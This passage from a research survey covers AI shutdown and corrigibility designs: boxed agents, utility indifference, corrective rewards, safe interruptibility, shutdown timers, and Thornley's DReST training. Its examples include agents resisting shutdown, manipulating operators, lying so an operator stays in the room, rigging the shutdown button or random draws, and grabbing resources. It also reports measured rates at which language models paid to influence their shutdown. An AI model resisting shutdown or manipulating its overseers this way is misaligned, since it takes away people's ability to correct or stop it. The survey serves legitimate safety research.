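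Ordinary experience can't settle the matter, so Cohen and colleagues use the agent's prior, the weight it gives each model before seeing any data. Every model is a program with two working memories. One has a limited number of cells and is available while the program predicts an episode. The other is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. Each extra cell of limited memory multiplies the model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1.

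If a model makes reward depend on what the operator does outside the room, it has to compute those outside events while predicting the episode, which uses limited memory. A model in which reward depends only on events in the room can leave the outside world unchanged during the episode and update it between episodes. At β = 0.1, a model that needs ten more memory cells starts with a weight 10 billion times smaller, other things being equal. Because the two models predict the same data, experience never changes the ratio of their weights.

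Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events caused by actions in the same episode. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1. With probability 1, the agent's most probable model eventually becomes accurate about the results of the agent's actual behaviour. If β is small enough, then with probability close to 1 that model also ends up needing no more of the limited memory than a perfectly accurate model does. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more of this memory than that, so the agent's model ends up benign with probability close to 1.

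The argument depends on the assumption about memory, and the evidence for that assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and, for each, found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. The networks tended to be wider for larger environments, from a width of 8 for a task with 3 state variables to 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24. But programmers often choose widths by habit, and the widths for those two tasks differed by a factor of four even though the tasks were the same size. Cohen and colleagues say that the next step would be to compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but that they found no such data.

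The assumption may also be wrong, because a model has to represent what the operator expects to happen outside to predict the operator's replies, and it might reuse that work to track outside events with few extra resources. David Krueger raised this objection in the forum discussion against an earlier version of the design, which penalised computing time instead of memory, but it seems to apply to memory as well. Cohen replied that no operator imagines every outside event that matters, so the reuse would save only part of the work.

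### Before the agent has learned

The theorem doesn't give a date by which the agent becomes safe. One participant in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked for such a bound and pointed out that a single bad episode might be a disaster. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal answer. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when the agent expects to learn more from them. The mentor's episodes become rarer, and the agent ends up earning at least as much reward as the mentor would. Because the mentor does the exploring, the agent doesn't have to try dangerous actions to find out what they do. The mentor can also show the agent early on that reward stops when the door opens. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn this fact long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

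That is plausible, but the designer still has to choose β. A smaller β makes the harmful models less likely, but the agent then needs more experience before it accepts any model detailed enough to be useful. The designer can't safely find the right value by trial and error, because the errors might be irreversible.

### Side effects through the operator

The room removes the agent's reasons to influence the outside world but not its reasons to influence the operator. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, objected that the agent would hack the operator's mind for maximum reward if it could. For example, it might convince the operator of a worldview in which the agent deserves generous rewards. The operator might then leave the room and spread that view. The agent doesn't aim for this, but it has no reason to prevent it.

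Cohen replied that surprising harms are rare when nothing selects for them, and that people could change the set-up after each failure. For example, a second person with the power to end the episode might watch the operator for signs of hypnosis. Wei Dai answered that blocking one form of manipulation after another makes it more likely that people will eventually meet a catastrophic form. This seems right if the agent is much better at persuasion than people are at noticing it. A designer also can't rule out side effects in general because, as Cohen said, they are "the only reason it's useful".

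Other objections have better answers:

- **Blackmail.** The agent could threaten to damage the outside world unless it gets a high reward. But it can act there only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.
- **Keeping the operator inside.** If someone describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, a truthful "yes" would send them out and cost the agent its remaining reward, so it says "no". The operator can remove this incentive by giving a single reward that ends the episode.
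- **Trade between episodes.** Successive episodes don't overlap, so they can't pay one another. A reader asked whether they might still cooperate without contact, each doing the others a favour because it expects them to reason in the same way. Cohen replied that the agent counts only what its own actions cause, so it would see no gain in this.

Making sure that the answers are correct is harder. Cohen suggests using the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal, so that the operators become better judges. But Wei Dai noted that the agent also optimises the counter-argument to convince, so it needs checking in turn, and the number of arguments to check grows exponentially. Cohen and colleagues also describe a version in which two agents in the box argue for opposite answers and the operator's verdict decides which one gets the reward.

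Nobody could run the agent as defined, because it would have to weigh an infinite list of programs, including some that simulate the entire world. A practical version could keep the room and the rule about the door, but its designers would need some other reason to expect that the agent's learned model treats the outside world as irrelevant to its reward.

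## Changing the objective without advance preparation

Armstrong and O'Rourke turn an agent with a switched reward into a transition agent by adding a single corrective reward at the moment of the switch. This equals the value the agent could still have expected from R minus the value it now expects from R′.

### One payment at the switch

As before, A is the total of R up to t and B′ is the total of R′ after t. Write h for the history at the switch, meaning everything that has happened so far. The payment depends on two numbers:

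- B*(h), the most R that the agent could still have expected after t if it had gone on pursuing R
- B′(h), the R′ that it now expects after t, given how it will behave from then on

The corrective reward is

$$C(h)=B^*(h)-B'(h).$$

After the switch, A and C(h) are fixed and only R′ can still change, so the agent maximises R′. Before the switch, it expects to receive

$$\mathbb{E}[A+C(h)+B']=\mathbb{E}[A+B^*(h)-B'(h)+B']=\mathbb{E}[A+B^*(h)].$$

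The two R′ terms cancel because B′(h) is the average of B′ given the history h. This leaves the total R from behaving as the agent does until t and then pursuing R as well as possible. An agent that maximises this quantity takes the same actions before t as one that maximises R for the whole run, so it is a transition agent.

The charge depends on the agent's later behaviour, but this does not make the definition circular. The charge is already settled when that behaviour begins, and from then on only R′ determines what the agent does. One can therefore work out the behaviour first and use it to calculate the charge.

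The workshop robot's three options now come out as follows.

| Job before the switch | R before t | Paid for lost R | R′ after t | Charged for R′ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paperclip by hand | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paperclip machine | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | **3** |
| Cleaning machine | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

The robot builds the paperclip machine, as a permanent R-maximiser would. The same correction also fixes the behaviour of the robot at the concert. If its objective changes between the entrance and the bar, the correction cancels whatever it would gain from extra customers. Only the penalties at the entrance then affect which policy it prefers, so it gives wristbands to people who look like adults.

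The cancellation works only if the charge matches what the agent expects. Suppose an outside accountant thinks the cleaning machine will do 1 unit of cleaning, while the robot expects 5. The robot is then charged only 1, expects a net gain of 4, and builds the machine. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the calculation to use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong.

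Their February and June 2018 versions define the agent differently. The February version starts from the switched reward and compensates only for what comes after t. In the June version, the agent has R′ as its reward for the whole run, so the compensation adds the entire expected total of R, including the part before t, and subtracts the entire total of R′. Under both definitions, the agent's objective before the switch is A + B*(h), so it behaves the same way. But if the agent expects no compensation, it falls back on the switched reward under the February definition and pursues R′ from the start under the June definition.

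### Exact behaviour and stability

With the full correction, the agent's expected total before t is the same as a permanent R-maximiser's, so it has no reason to remain an agent that will switch. The February version points out that it would be just as willing to hand its work over to a successor that pursues R for ever. In the June version, Armstrong and O'Rourke call the corrected objective a "pseudo-reward" and note that an agent could delete the correction without expecting to lose anything.

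Any small advantage can break a tie like this. For example, calculating the payment takes computing time that a permanent R-maximiser could use to make paperclips.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to leave a small share ε of R′ uncancelled. The correction becomes B*(h) − (1 − ε)B′(h), and the agent's expected total before the switch becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[A+B^*(h)+\varepsilon B'(h)].$$

Now an agent that hands over to a permanent R-maximiser loses ε times the R′ it would have earned. But the same term also gives the agent a reward for preparing. The cleaning machine scores 5ε, which is higher than the single paperclip's score when ε exceeds 0.2 and higher than the paperclip machine's score when ε exceeds 0.6.

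Suppose that the robot can also do 20 units of cleaning by hand after the switch, whatever it did before.

| ε | Most R it would give up to keep the switch | Score added by the cleaning machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 3 |

The protection grows with the total R′ the robot expects, while the distortion grows only with the extra R′ that comes from preparation. A small ε therefore works best when the new job is rewarding but needs little preparation.

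The February version proves that no single ε is safe for every pair of rewards. At ε = 0.01, a machine that does 301 units of cleaning scores 3.01, more than the paperclip machine. Multiplying R′ by 100 has a similar effect. The robot behaves the same after the switch, but the original cleaning machine now scores 5.

A designer who knows enough about both rewards can still choose a safe value. If preparation can raise the total of R′ by at most M, and any plan that departs from the best plan for R loses at least δ of R, then every ε below δ/M leaves the behaviour before t exactly right. But M grows with the agent's abilities. A robot that could build a thousand cleaning machines would need a far smaller ε than one that could build only one, and a smaller ε gives the robot less reason to keep the switch.

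Hudson instead breaks a similar tie with a fixed bonus for accepting updates. Apart from that bonus, the reward for an action is the long-run value it would have had under the original goal if the agent rejected all updates, whether or not the agent does reject them. Because the bonus doesn't grow with the reward available under the new goal, it gives the agent no reason to prepare for that goal. The agent might still want to collect the bonus repeatedly, so Hudson makes it myopic, meaning that it considers only the reward for its current choice. The values used as rewards already include the long-term planning, so someone must first be able to estimate them.

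Other work suggests that an agent can be indifferent to a switch and still protect its objective. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that runs a car factory, making petrol cars until someone presses a button and electric cars afterwards. The agent avoids actions that would materially change its reward function, even when those actions wouldn't interrupt production. If there is some chance of a button press, it also protects the part of its reward that applies only after the press. The paper describes the mechanism behind this second incentive as hard to explain informally. The agent tolerates edits that don't affect its choices, such as a slight increase in the reward for electric cars that keeps it below the reward for petrol cars.

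### The lottery as a substitute for the payment

The lottery in Armstrong and O'Rourke's footnote faces the same trade-off, with the probability p of a "yes" in place of ε. It pays (1 − p)(R − pR′) after a "yes" and p²R′ after a "no", so before the draw the agent expects

$$p(1-p)\,(R_{yes}-pR'_{yes})+(1-p)\,p^2R'_{no}=p(1-p)\left[R_{yes}+p\,(R'_{no}-R'_{yes})\right],$$

where the subscripts mark the totals that it would reach after each answer. The factor in front is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. Inside the brackets is the total of R, plus p times the extra R′ that the agent gains by switching.

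In the workshop example, the broom, which cleans only if the robot later chooses to sweep, scores 5p. It beats the paperclip machine when p exceeds 0.6, the same threshold as for ε. Stability also works the same way. If the robot could do 20 units of cleaning by hand after a "no", handing over to a permanent R-maximiser would lower its score by 20p, or 0.2 of a paperclip at p = 0.01.

A machine that cleans by itself gets no credit under the lottery but scores 5ε under the correction. The lottery also rewards only what actually happens, so nobody has to estimate how much R the agent would have received without the switch.

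But the lottery has a serious weakness if the robot can influence the draw. At p = 0.01, the paperclip machine is worth about 0.03 before the draw. If the robot could force a "yes", the machine would be worth 2.97, a hundred times as much. The lottery therefore removes the robot's interest in the switch but gives it a strong incentive to manipulate the random number generator. A designer would need a draw that no agent could predict or disturb. For a related design, Armstrong (2010) had already recommended a quantum measurement over a coin toss in *Utility indifference*, to keep the probability constant.

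### From explosives to a shutdown button

*Utility indifference* began this line of work. It describes an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to detonate explosives if the AI turns against humanity. A capable AI would take control of the explosives first, so Armstrong proposes making it indifferent to whether they go off.

The method adjusts the AI's utility function u, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. Let X be a random event with two outcomes, one of which will almost certainly detonate the explosives. Among the courses of events that share a history up to X, let $U_1$ be the average utility if X leads to detonation and $U_0$ the average if it doesn't. Where X leads to detonation, the new utility is

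$$v=u-U_1+U_0,$$

and elsewhere v equals u. The average of v is then $U_0$ for both outcomes. If successful defection is worth 100 to the AI and being blown up is worth 0, the adjustment adds 100 to the explosions. Before X, the AI makes the same choices whatever the probability of detonation. The corrective reward has the same form, with a payment for what the agent would otherwise have had and a charge for what it gets.

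An AI with this utility function may still try to defect. Armstrong hopes only that it won't disarm the explosives first, because a plan with fewer steps has fewer ways to fail. He also warns that an AI that redesigns itself might undermine the adjustment. It seems likely to pass the indifference on to its new version, but it might, for instance, raise the value of defecting in situations where X never happens.

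*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people and so have a motive to manipulate what people teach them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) used indifference to study a shutdown button. An AI system is corrigible, in that paper's sense, if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it.

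In their model the agent acts, observes whether people have pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function $U_N$ and another, $U_S$, that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, it receives $U_N$. If somebody does, it receives $U_S$ plus an adjustment that depends on its first action $a_1$:

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed};a_1].$$

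Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down when people press the button, and that it won't sacrifice any expected $U_N$ in the unpressed case to make a press more or less likely. Before the press, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises $U_N$ and believes that nobody will press the button.

That last result has bad consequences. For example, an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site could design the machinery to stop when somebody presses the button, but it won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to do so. Leaving the feature out may lower $U_S$ disastrously, but the adjustment compensates the agent for the whole loss. Soares and colleagues observe that any agent that exactly maximises $U_N$ before the press must behave this way. Leaving a share of $U_S$ uncancelled would give the agent a reason to make the machinery stoppable, but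 this is the ε correction again, and it would distort the agent's normal work in the same way.

The other consequence appears when a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It can instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average $U_N$ in the unpressed case is 10. The adjustment gives the agent that average when the arm presses the button, so building the arm raises its expected utility to 10. An agent that can't reach the button might instead do something destructive after bad news to make people press it.

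This fault comes from averaging over the unpressed cases before the coin lands. If the adjustment were based on what the agent would have received in the same circumstances without a press, tails would bring 0 with or without the arm, and the arm would be useless. Soares and colleagues suggest that such counterfactual reasoning might help. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward avoids the problem when the switch comes on a fixed date, because the reward depends on the agent's actual history at the switch, including any bad luck, and there is no unswitched case to average over.

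The machinery problem remains in both designs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) likewise finds that the version of indifference it examines doesn't cause an agent to preserve shutdown in the subagents it builds. That version compensates the agent only for what it would have received from the button onwards. The agent lets people switch it off if a detour around the button leaves it slightly worse off than the direct route, so whether it allows shutdown depends on the details of the environment.

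### Learners that ignore interruptions

The designs so far assume an agent that knows its environment and plans perfectly. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers agents that are still learning. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half of the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot gets no reward for outdoor work when this happens, that work averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The designer meant the interruptions to protect the robot, but it learned from them as if they were part of its task.

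Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, as though the agent itself had decided to stop. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as well as it would if nobody were to interrupt it again. Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate Q of the value of each action in each state. After every step, Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes there. If a person forces the agent to take a bad action, this does not affect Q-learning's estimate of the previous action, but Sarsa lowers its estimate.

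In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the agent chooses between two routines. The first gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 2, but passes through a state where people may interrupt it. The second gives 0.9 at every step without interruptions, for a total of 1.8. If the probability of interruption is at least one half, the first routine is worth at most 1.75. A Sarsa agent therefore learns to choose the second routine, while a Q-learning agent still chooses the first.

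Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it update with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one that the person forced on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that the repair amounts to a corrective reward. Suppose that the agent would have chosen action a in the next state s′, and the interruption makes it take a′. The correction to the update is

$$\alpha\gamma\,[Q(s',a)-Q(s',a')],$$

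where α, the learning rate, controls how far each update moves the estimate. For Q-learning the correction is zero.

The guarantee makes interruption less reliable in practice. An agent that people always interrupt at the same spot never learns what lies beyond it, so Orseau and Armstrong let the interruption fail at random, with a probability that shrinks over time. They prove, for example, that a failure probability of c/log t after t steps is sufficient, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, interruptions would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes them more reliable but slows the agent's exploration.

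Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists this work among the formal results that people use to argue that shutting down advanced agents need not be difficult. Orseau and Armstrong do offer it as a counterexample to the worry that shutdown will be difficult, and they extend the proof to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. But the proofs cover particular algorithms and describe long-run behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether one can easily do the same for policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly and include PPO, the algorithm in Pardo and colleagues' hopper experiments.

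### Several changes and several agents

A designer who gets an objective wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so one switch may not be enough. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) extends indifference to repeated updates. Its agent has a permanent "container" reward function, which holds a "payload" that people can replace through an input terminal. Without a correction, the agent would gain by manipulating people into uploading a payload that returned enormous rewards. A balancing term based on Armstrong's methods keeps the agent's expected future reward the same whatever happens at the terminal.

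When there is more than one agent, it is not enough for each to be indifferent to changes in its own objective. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Adam's braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to prevent it by following too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely even in snow. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that certain learners avoid such effects if they can observe every agent's actions. Learners that observe only their own actions need a signal that marks each interruption, so they can discard the affected experience.

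In *Indifference* (2019), Stuart Armstrong adapted the example to two racing cars, using a formalism developed with Henrik Åslund. The cars are training on a cold track for a race in the tropics. When a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice. Car 1 has a 0.6 chance of winning and Car 2 has 0.4. If Car 2 forces Car 1 onto the ice, the controllers brake Car 1 and Car 2 is sure to win, which raises Car 2's expected reward from 0.4 to 1. Car 1 has no reason to resist, because the compensation ensures that it loses nothing.

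When any agent's objective changes, the 2019 design gives every agent a correction equal to what that agent expected under the old set of objectives minus what it expects under the new set.

| | Expected before braking | Expected after braking | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| Car 2 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |

Neither car now gains from the braking. The design also allows the objectives to change at every step, and each agent always acts as though the current ones will last forever.

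In these figures, ice affects the race only through the controllers. The correction compares expectations at the moment of braking, when Car 1 is already on the ice, so the design removes the incentive to provoke an intervention but not the incentive to cause the problem that leads to one. If skidding alone had reduced Car 1's chance to 0.3, Car 2 would be left with 0.7 after the correction and would still have a reason to push.

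In the discussion of the post, David Manheim asked how designers would notice such interactions, since the racing example is obvious only because someone made it obvious. He compared it to other cases in which agents that behave well separately corrupt a larger system together. Armstrong replied that ordinary indifference had worked exactly as designed, and that designers have to build in mutual indifference specifically.

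Manheim agreed that the new design was a step forward but thought it assumed away several key problems. The design needs a settled definition of what is optimal for several agents at once. It also needs extensive knowledge of every agent, so a newcomer could break the arrangement. A third car without a correction, for instance, would gain by pushing either of the others onto the ice. A designer who can compute another agent's reward function well enough to correct for it might also be able to exploit that agent. These objections seem right for agents that belong to different owners. A single company that trains all the cars could answer some of them, since it would at least know every reward function.

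### Long-term incentives before the switch

The proof that a corrected agent ignores the coming change also shows that, until t, the agent keeps every long-term incentive that R gives it. Suppose that the switch is ten minutes away and that R would give a reward of 1 per minute for ten years. An agent with a truncated reward would spend two minutes protecting itself against immediate shutdown only if the risk exceeded 20 per cent. The corrected agent will receive ten years' worth of R at the switch, provided that it could still have earned that much. It would lose this reward if it were shut down earlier, so its threshold is about 4 in 10 million, the same as for an agent that never switches, and bringing the switch forward doesn't raise it.

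The same reward increases with every resource the agent holds at t that it could have used for R. Even in the last minute before t, the agent has a reason to acquire computing power that would be useful for years. The R′-maximiser then inherits this computing power and may have its own uses for it.

The machines the agent has built may also keep serving R after its objective changes. The workshop robot has no incentive to prevent its later self from dismantling the paperclip machine, because B*(h) is calculated as though that self still aimed to make paperclips. But if people plan to dismantle the machine at t, B*(h) is lower by 3, so before t the robot would give up almost 3 paperclips to make the machine impossible to remove. An agent that doesn't resist a change to its objective can therefore still resist people's attempts to undo what it did under the old one.

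Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that indifference methods can make an agent with a potentially dangerous reward safer, even if nobody understands the details of that reward. A corrective reward does this only at the switch. If R would lead an agent to seize a data centre, the corrected agent still has just as much reason to seize it before t. The method suits a designer who would be fairly comfortable with R running indefinitely but wants to be able to change it. A designer who fears R's long-term incentives would do better with a truncated reward or a shutdown timer, but would have to give up long-term work.

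Sometimes the designer wants the agent to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that people interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. It shouldn't resist, but it should arrange its work so that the pause does little damage. A robot with a full correction might start mixing concrete at 1:59 and let it set in the mixer. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

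## Stopping at a set time and stopping on command

A shutdown timer is a reward design under which an agent's best policy is to be off by a set time. It has the form of a switched reward, but the next objective is to be off, and the designer wants the agent to prepare for it.

### A penalty for still running

Suppose that a task lasts τ steps and that its reward at each step lies between $r_{min}$ and $r_{max}$. At the step after the task, the agent gets 0 if it is off. If it is still running, it gets

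$$-C\,\tau\,(r_{max}-r_{min}),$$

where C is a number above 1 that the designer chooses. The best and worst ways of doing the task differ by at most τ($r_{max}$ − $r_{min}$), so the penalty is C times everything at stake in the task.

If some policy is certain to be off in time, then the best policy is off in time with probability at least 1 − 1/C. To prove this, take any policy that is off in time with probability p. Even if it earns the highest reward at every step, its expected total is at most

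$$\tau r_{max}-(1-p)\,C\,\tau\,(r_{max}-r_{min}).$$

If p is below 1 − 1/C, then (1 − p)C is greater than 1, and this total is less than $\tau r_{min}$. A policy that is certain to be off earns at least $\tau r_{min}$, however badly it does the task, so the first policy can't be the best one.

The penalty is tied to a date, so the agent's plans are time consistent and it will not later want to call off the shutdown. The agent also has no reason to slow down its own clock, because a slow clock would make it run past the end time and incur the penalty, which it counts in full when it considers tampering.

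### How much the agent will spend on being off

In a task of 600 one-second steps, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and C = 1,000, the penalty is 600,000. Cutting the chance of still running from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 reduces the expected penalty by 0.0009 × 600,000 = 540, while the total reward for the task is at most 600. So the agent would give up nine of its ten minutes of work for this small gain in reliability.

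Critics of the timer object that a capable agent can never be sure it will be off after the end date. It might build a second machine to check and, if necessary, cut its power. That machine would have to outlast the end date and be strong enough to overcome any obstacle, so a design meant to keep the agent's influence short would extend that influence.

Defenders of the timer reply that the proof assumes a policy under which the agent is certain to be off. If the agent can also add a guaranteed shutdown to any course of action without changing its other effects, it gains nothing from insurance. Because real hardware can fail, they recommend keeping C low enough that the remaining risk doesn't justify a second machine.

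The numbers support this reply only when C is well below 1,000. If an ordinary shutdown fails with probability f, the same proof gives a guarantee of 1 − 1/C − f. With f at 1 in 1,000, the ten-minute task gives these figures.

| C | Penalty | Guaranteed chance of being off | Reward the agent would give up to cut f to 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200 | 49.9% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 89.9% | 5.4 |
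| 100 | 60,000 | 98.9% | 54 |
| 1,000 | 600,000 | 99.8% | 540 |

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which the agent loses everything it could earn from the task if it switches off. Usually it loses only a second or so of work. An agent with C = 10 will readily give up a reward of 1 to avoid a penalty of 6,000, and will spend only about five seconds on extra insurance. A designer who knows that the agent will lose little by switching off should therefore choose a small C.

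A small C doesn't help if the agent has time to spare. If it finishes the task in five minutes and can earn no more reward, it can spend the other five on insurance without losing any, however little the insurance is worth. One remedy is to have the agent choose the plan that uses the least energy among those that are good enough. But such an agent no longer maximises its reward, so the proof doesn't cover it.

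The penalty does correct one fault of a plain end date, which led the laundry robot to keep working after its ten minutes in case its clock was fast. If another second of work is worth 1 and the penalty is 600,000, an agent stops as soon as it estimates more than a 1 in 600,000 chance that the extra second will take it past the end.

### A timer is not a transition agent

The timer and the corrective reward serve different purposes. An agent with a corrective reward keeps R's long-term incentives until t, while an agent with a timer has a short horizon, so it does no long-term work toward R.

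The timer also gives people no control once the agent has started. By the k/T rule, an agent that expects to be interrupted in the second minute still has as much reason to prevent it as any other agent with eight minutes of rewarded work left. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) consider the timer helpful but doubt that designers can always find a duration long enough for useful work and short enough for safety.

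### Why indifference is the wrong target

People often want to decide later when an agent should stop. A corrective reward can make the agent exactly indifferent between continuing and stopping, but then any small advantage to either option will make the agent prefer it. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley argues that no set of exact trade-offs can solve this problem.

His argument concerns trajectories, which are possible courses of an agent's whole run. He counts an agent as preferring one option to another if it would reliably choose the first. To be useful, an agent that makes money for its owner must prefer a long run that makes $2 to a long run that makes $1. Both can be compared with a short run, in which a person presses the shutdown button early. If the agent is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short one. If it is indifferent between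 the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run. Either way, it prefers one to the other in some pair of long and short runs, and may therefore have a reason to prevent or cause a press of the button.

The argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People's preferences often have gaps. Someone who can't choose between careers as an accountant and a clown will probably still be undecided if one salary goes up by a dollar. Thornley proposes giving agents such gaps between all trajectories of different lengths. The agent would have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition that Thornley and colleagues abbreviate to POST.

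### Why such an agent should not pay to delay shutdown

Suppose an agent collects one coin a minute. There is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the button after five minutes, and otherwise the agent runs for ten. It can spend one coin to interfere with the button and cut the chance of an early press to 10 per cent.

| | Coins if it runs for 5 minutes | Coins if it runs for 10 minutes | Expected coins |
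|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | **5** | **10** | 7.5 |
| Pay to interfere | 4 | 9 | **8.5** |

An ordinary coin-maximiser pays to interfere with the button because this makes the longer run more likely. An agent with POST preferences doesn't count that as a gain. It compares the two plans for each run length, finds that paying leaves it one coin worse off in both cases, and doesn't interfere. It also wouldn't pay to have the button pressed sooner.

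This reasoning works only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off at one or more lengths and better off at none. Suppose the same coin buys a tool that jams the button and also digs up three extra coins after the fifth minute. The agent then has 4 coins instead of 5 in the short run but 12 instead of 10 in the long run. Neither plan is better at both lengths, so the agent might sometimes buy the tool. Thornley and colleagues therefore assume that for every way of resisting there is a similar plan that allows shutdown and does slightly better, such as buying a tool that only digs. Thornley thinks people can ensure this by making interference with the button always use up at least a small amount of the agent's resources.

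### Training an agent to choose lengths at random

Thornley and colleagues treat random choice between two options as the sign that an agent lacks a preference between them. Their training method, DReST (discounted reward for same-length trajectories), rewards an agent less for repeating a length it has already chosen. The agent goes through a series of runs in the same environment and can't tell one run from another. In run i, a coin of value c brings a reward of

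$$\lambda^{\,N-(i-1)/k}\cdot\frac{c}{m},$$

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen a run of this length in the series, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most that it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes perfect performance worth the same at every length.

A series of two runs with two possible lengths and λ = 0.9 shows why this favours random choice. If the agent collects everything it can, it gets a reward of 1 in the first run. In the second, it gets $0.9^{0.5}$, or 0.949, if it repeats the first length, and $0.9^{-0.5}$, or 1.054, if it doesn't. An agent that always chooses the long run gets 1.949 in total. Alternating would give 2.054, but the agent can't reliably alternate because it doesn't know which run it is in. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability one half, for an expected total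 of 2.001. Thornley and colleagues prove that, in any series of more than one run, every optimal policy chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

They tested the method in small grids. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best policy collects a coin worth 2 in the shorter run and a coin worth 3 in the longer one. Their measure of neutrality is 1 for an agent that chooses the two lengths equally often and 0 for one that always chooses the same length.

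| Average of ten agents | Neutrality | Share of available coins collected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The ordinary agents almost always delayed the end, while the DReST agents did so about half the time. The DReST agents learned to collect coins in about as many runs as the others.

A designer may not know m for a complicated task, so Thornley and colleagues left it out and varied the value of one of two coins, keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10. A score of 0.5 is a weak standard, because an agent that chooses one length 89 per cent of the time still reaches it. They respond that even such an agent would have no good reason to use resources to shift the odds further. They compare doing so to freely deciding to toss a biased coin and then paying to bias it more.

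The same comparison supports the inference from an agent's behavior in training to its behavior in use. The grids contain no chance events, so an agent there picks a length directly, whereas an agent in the world can only change the odds of being shut down. If an agent won't choose a longer run when it would give up nothing by doing so, Thornley and colleagues expect it to be unwilling to give something up for better odds of one. They describe their detailed argument for this as somewhat speculative.

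### Results with language models

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural networks. Agents trained with DReST scored higher on usefulness, the share of available coins an agent collects for its chosen length, than agents trained with an ordinary reward. The improvement was 11 per cent with PPO and 18 per cent with A2C, another common learning algorithm.

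The choice of A2C matters because it, like PPO, is a policy-search method that Orseau and Armstrong's proofs don't cover. Thornley and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which A2C learned to resist shutdown in a grid where a learner based on value estimates allowed it.

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested the models in a kind of situation that was absent from the training, in which a model could pay to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

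| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it is the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that random choice in training carries over to unwillingness to pay. But the theory predicts that such a model should never pay, and these models still pay about a quarter of the time. The second row looks much better because it counts only each model's most likely choice. An operator could make a model always make that choice, but the model would no longer choose at random between lengths.

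### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents can perform arbitrarily badly. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press a button and collect 1,000 in a longer one. An ordinary agent presses the button. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages about 500 coins. It still counts as fully useful, because the measure compares it only with other agents that had a run of the same length. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they haven't paid their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. That reasoning ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely.

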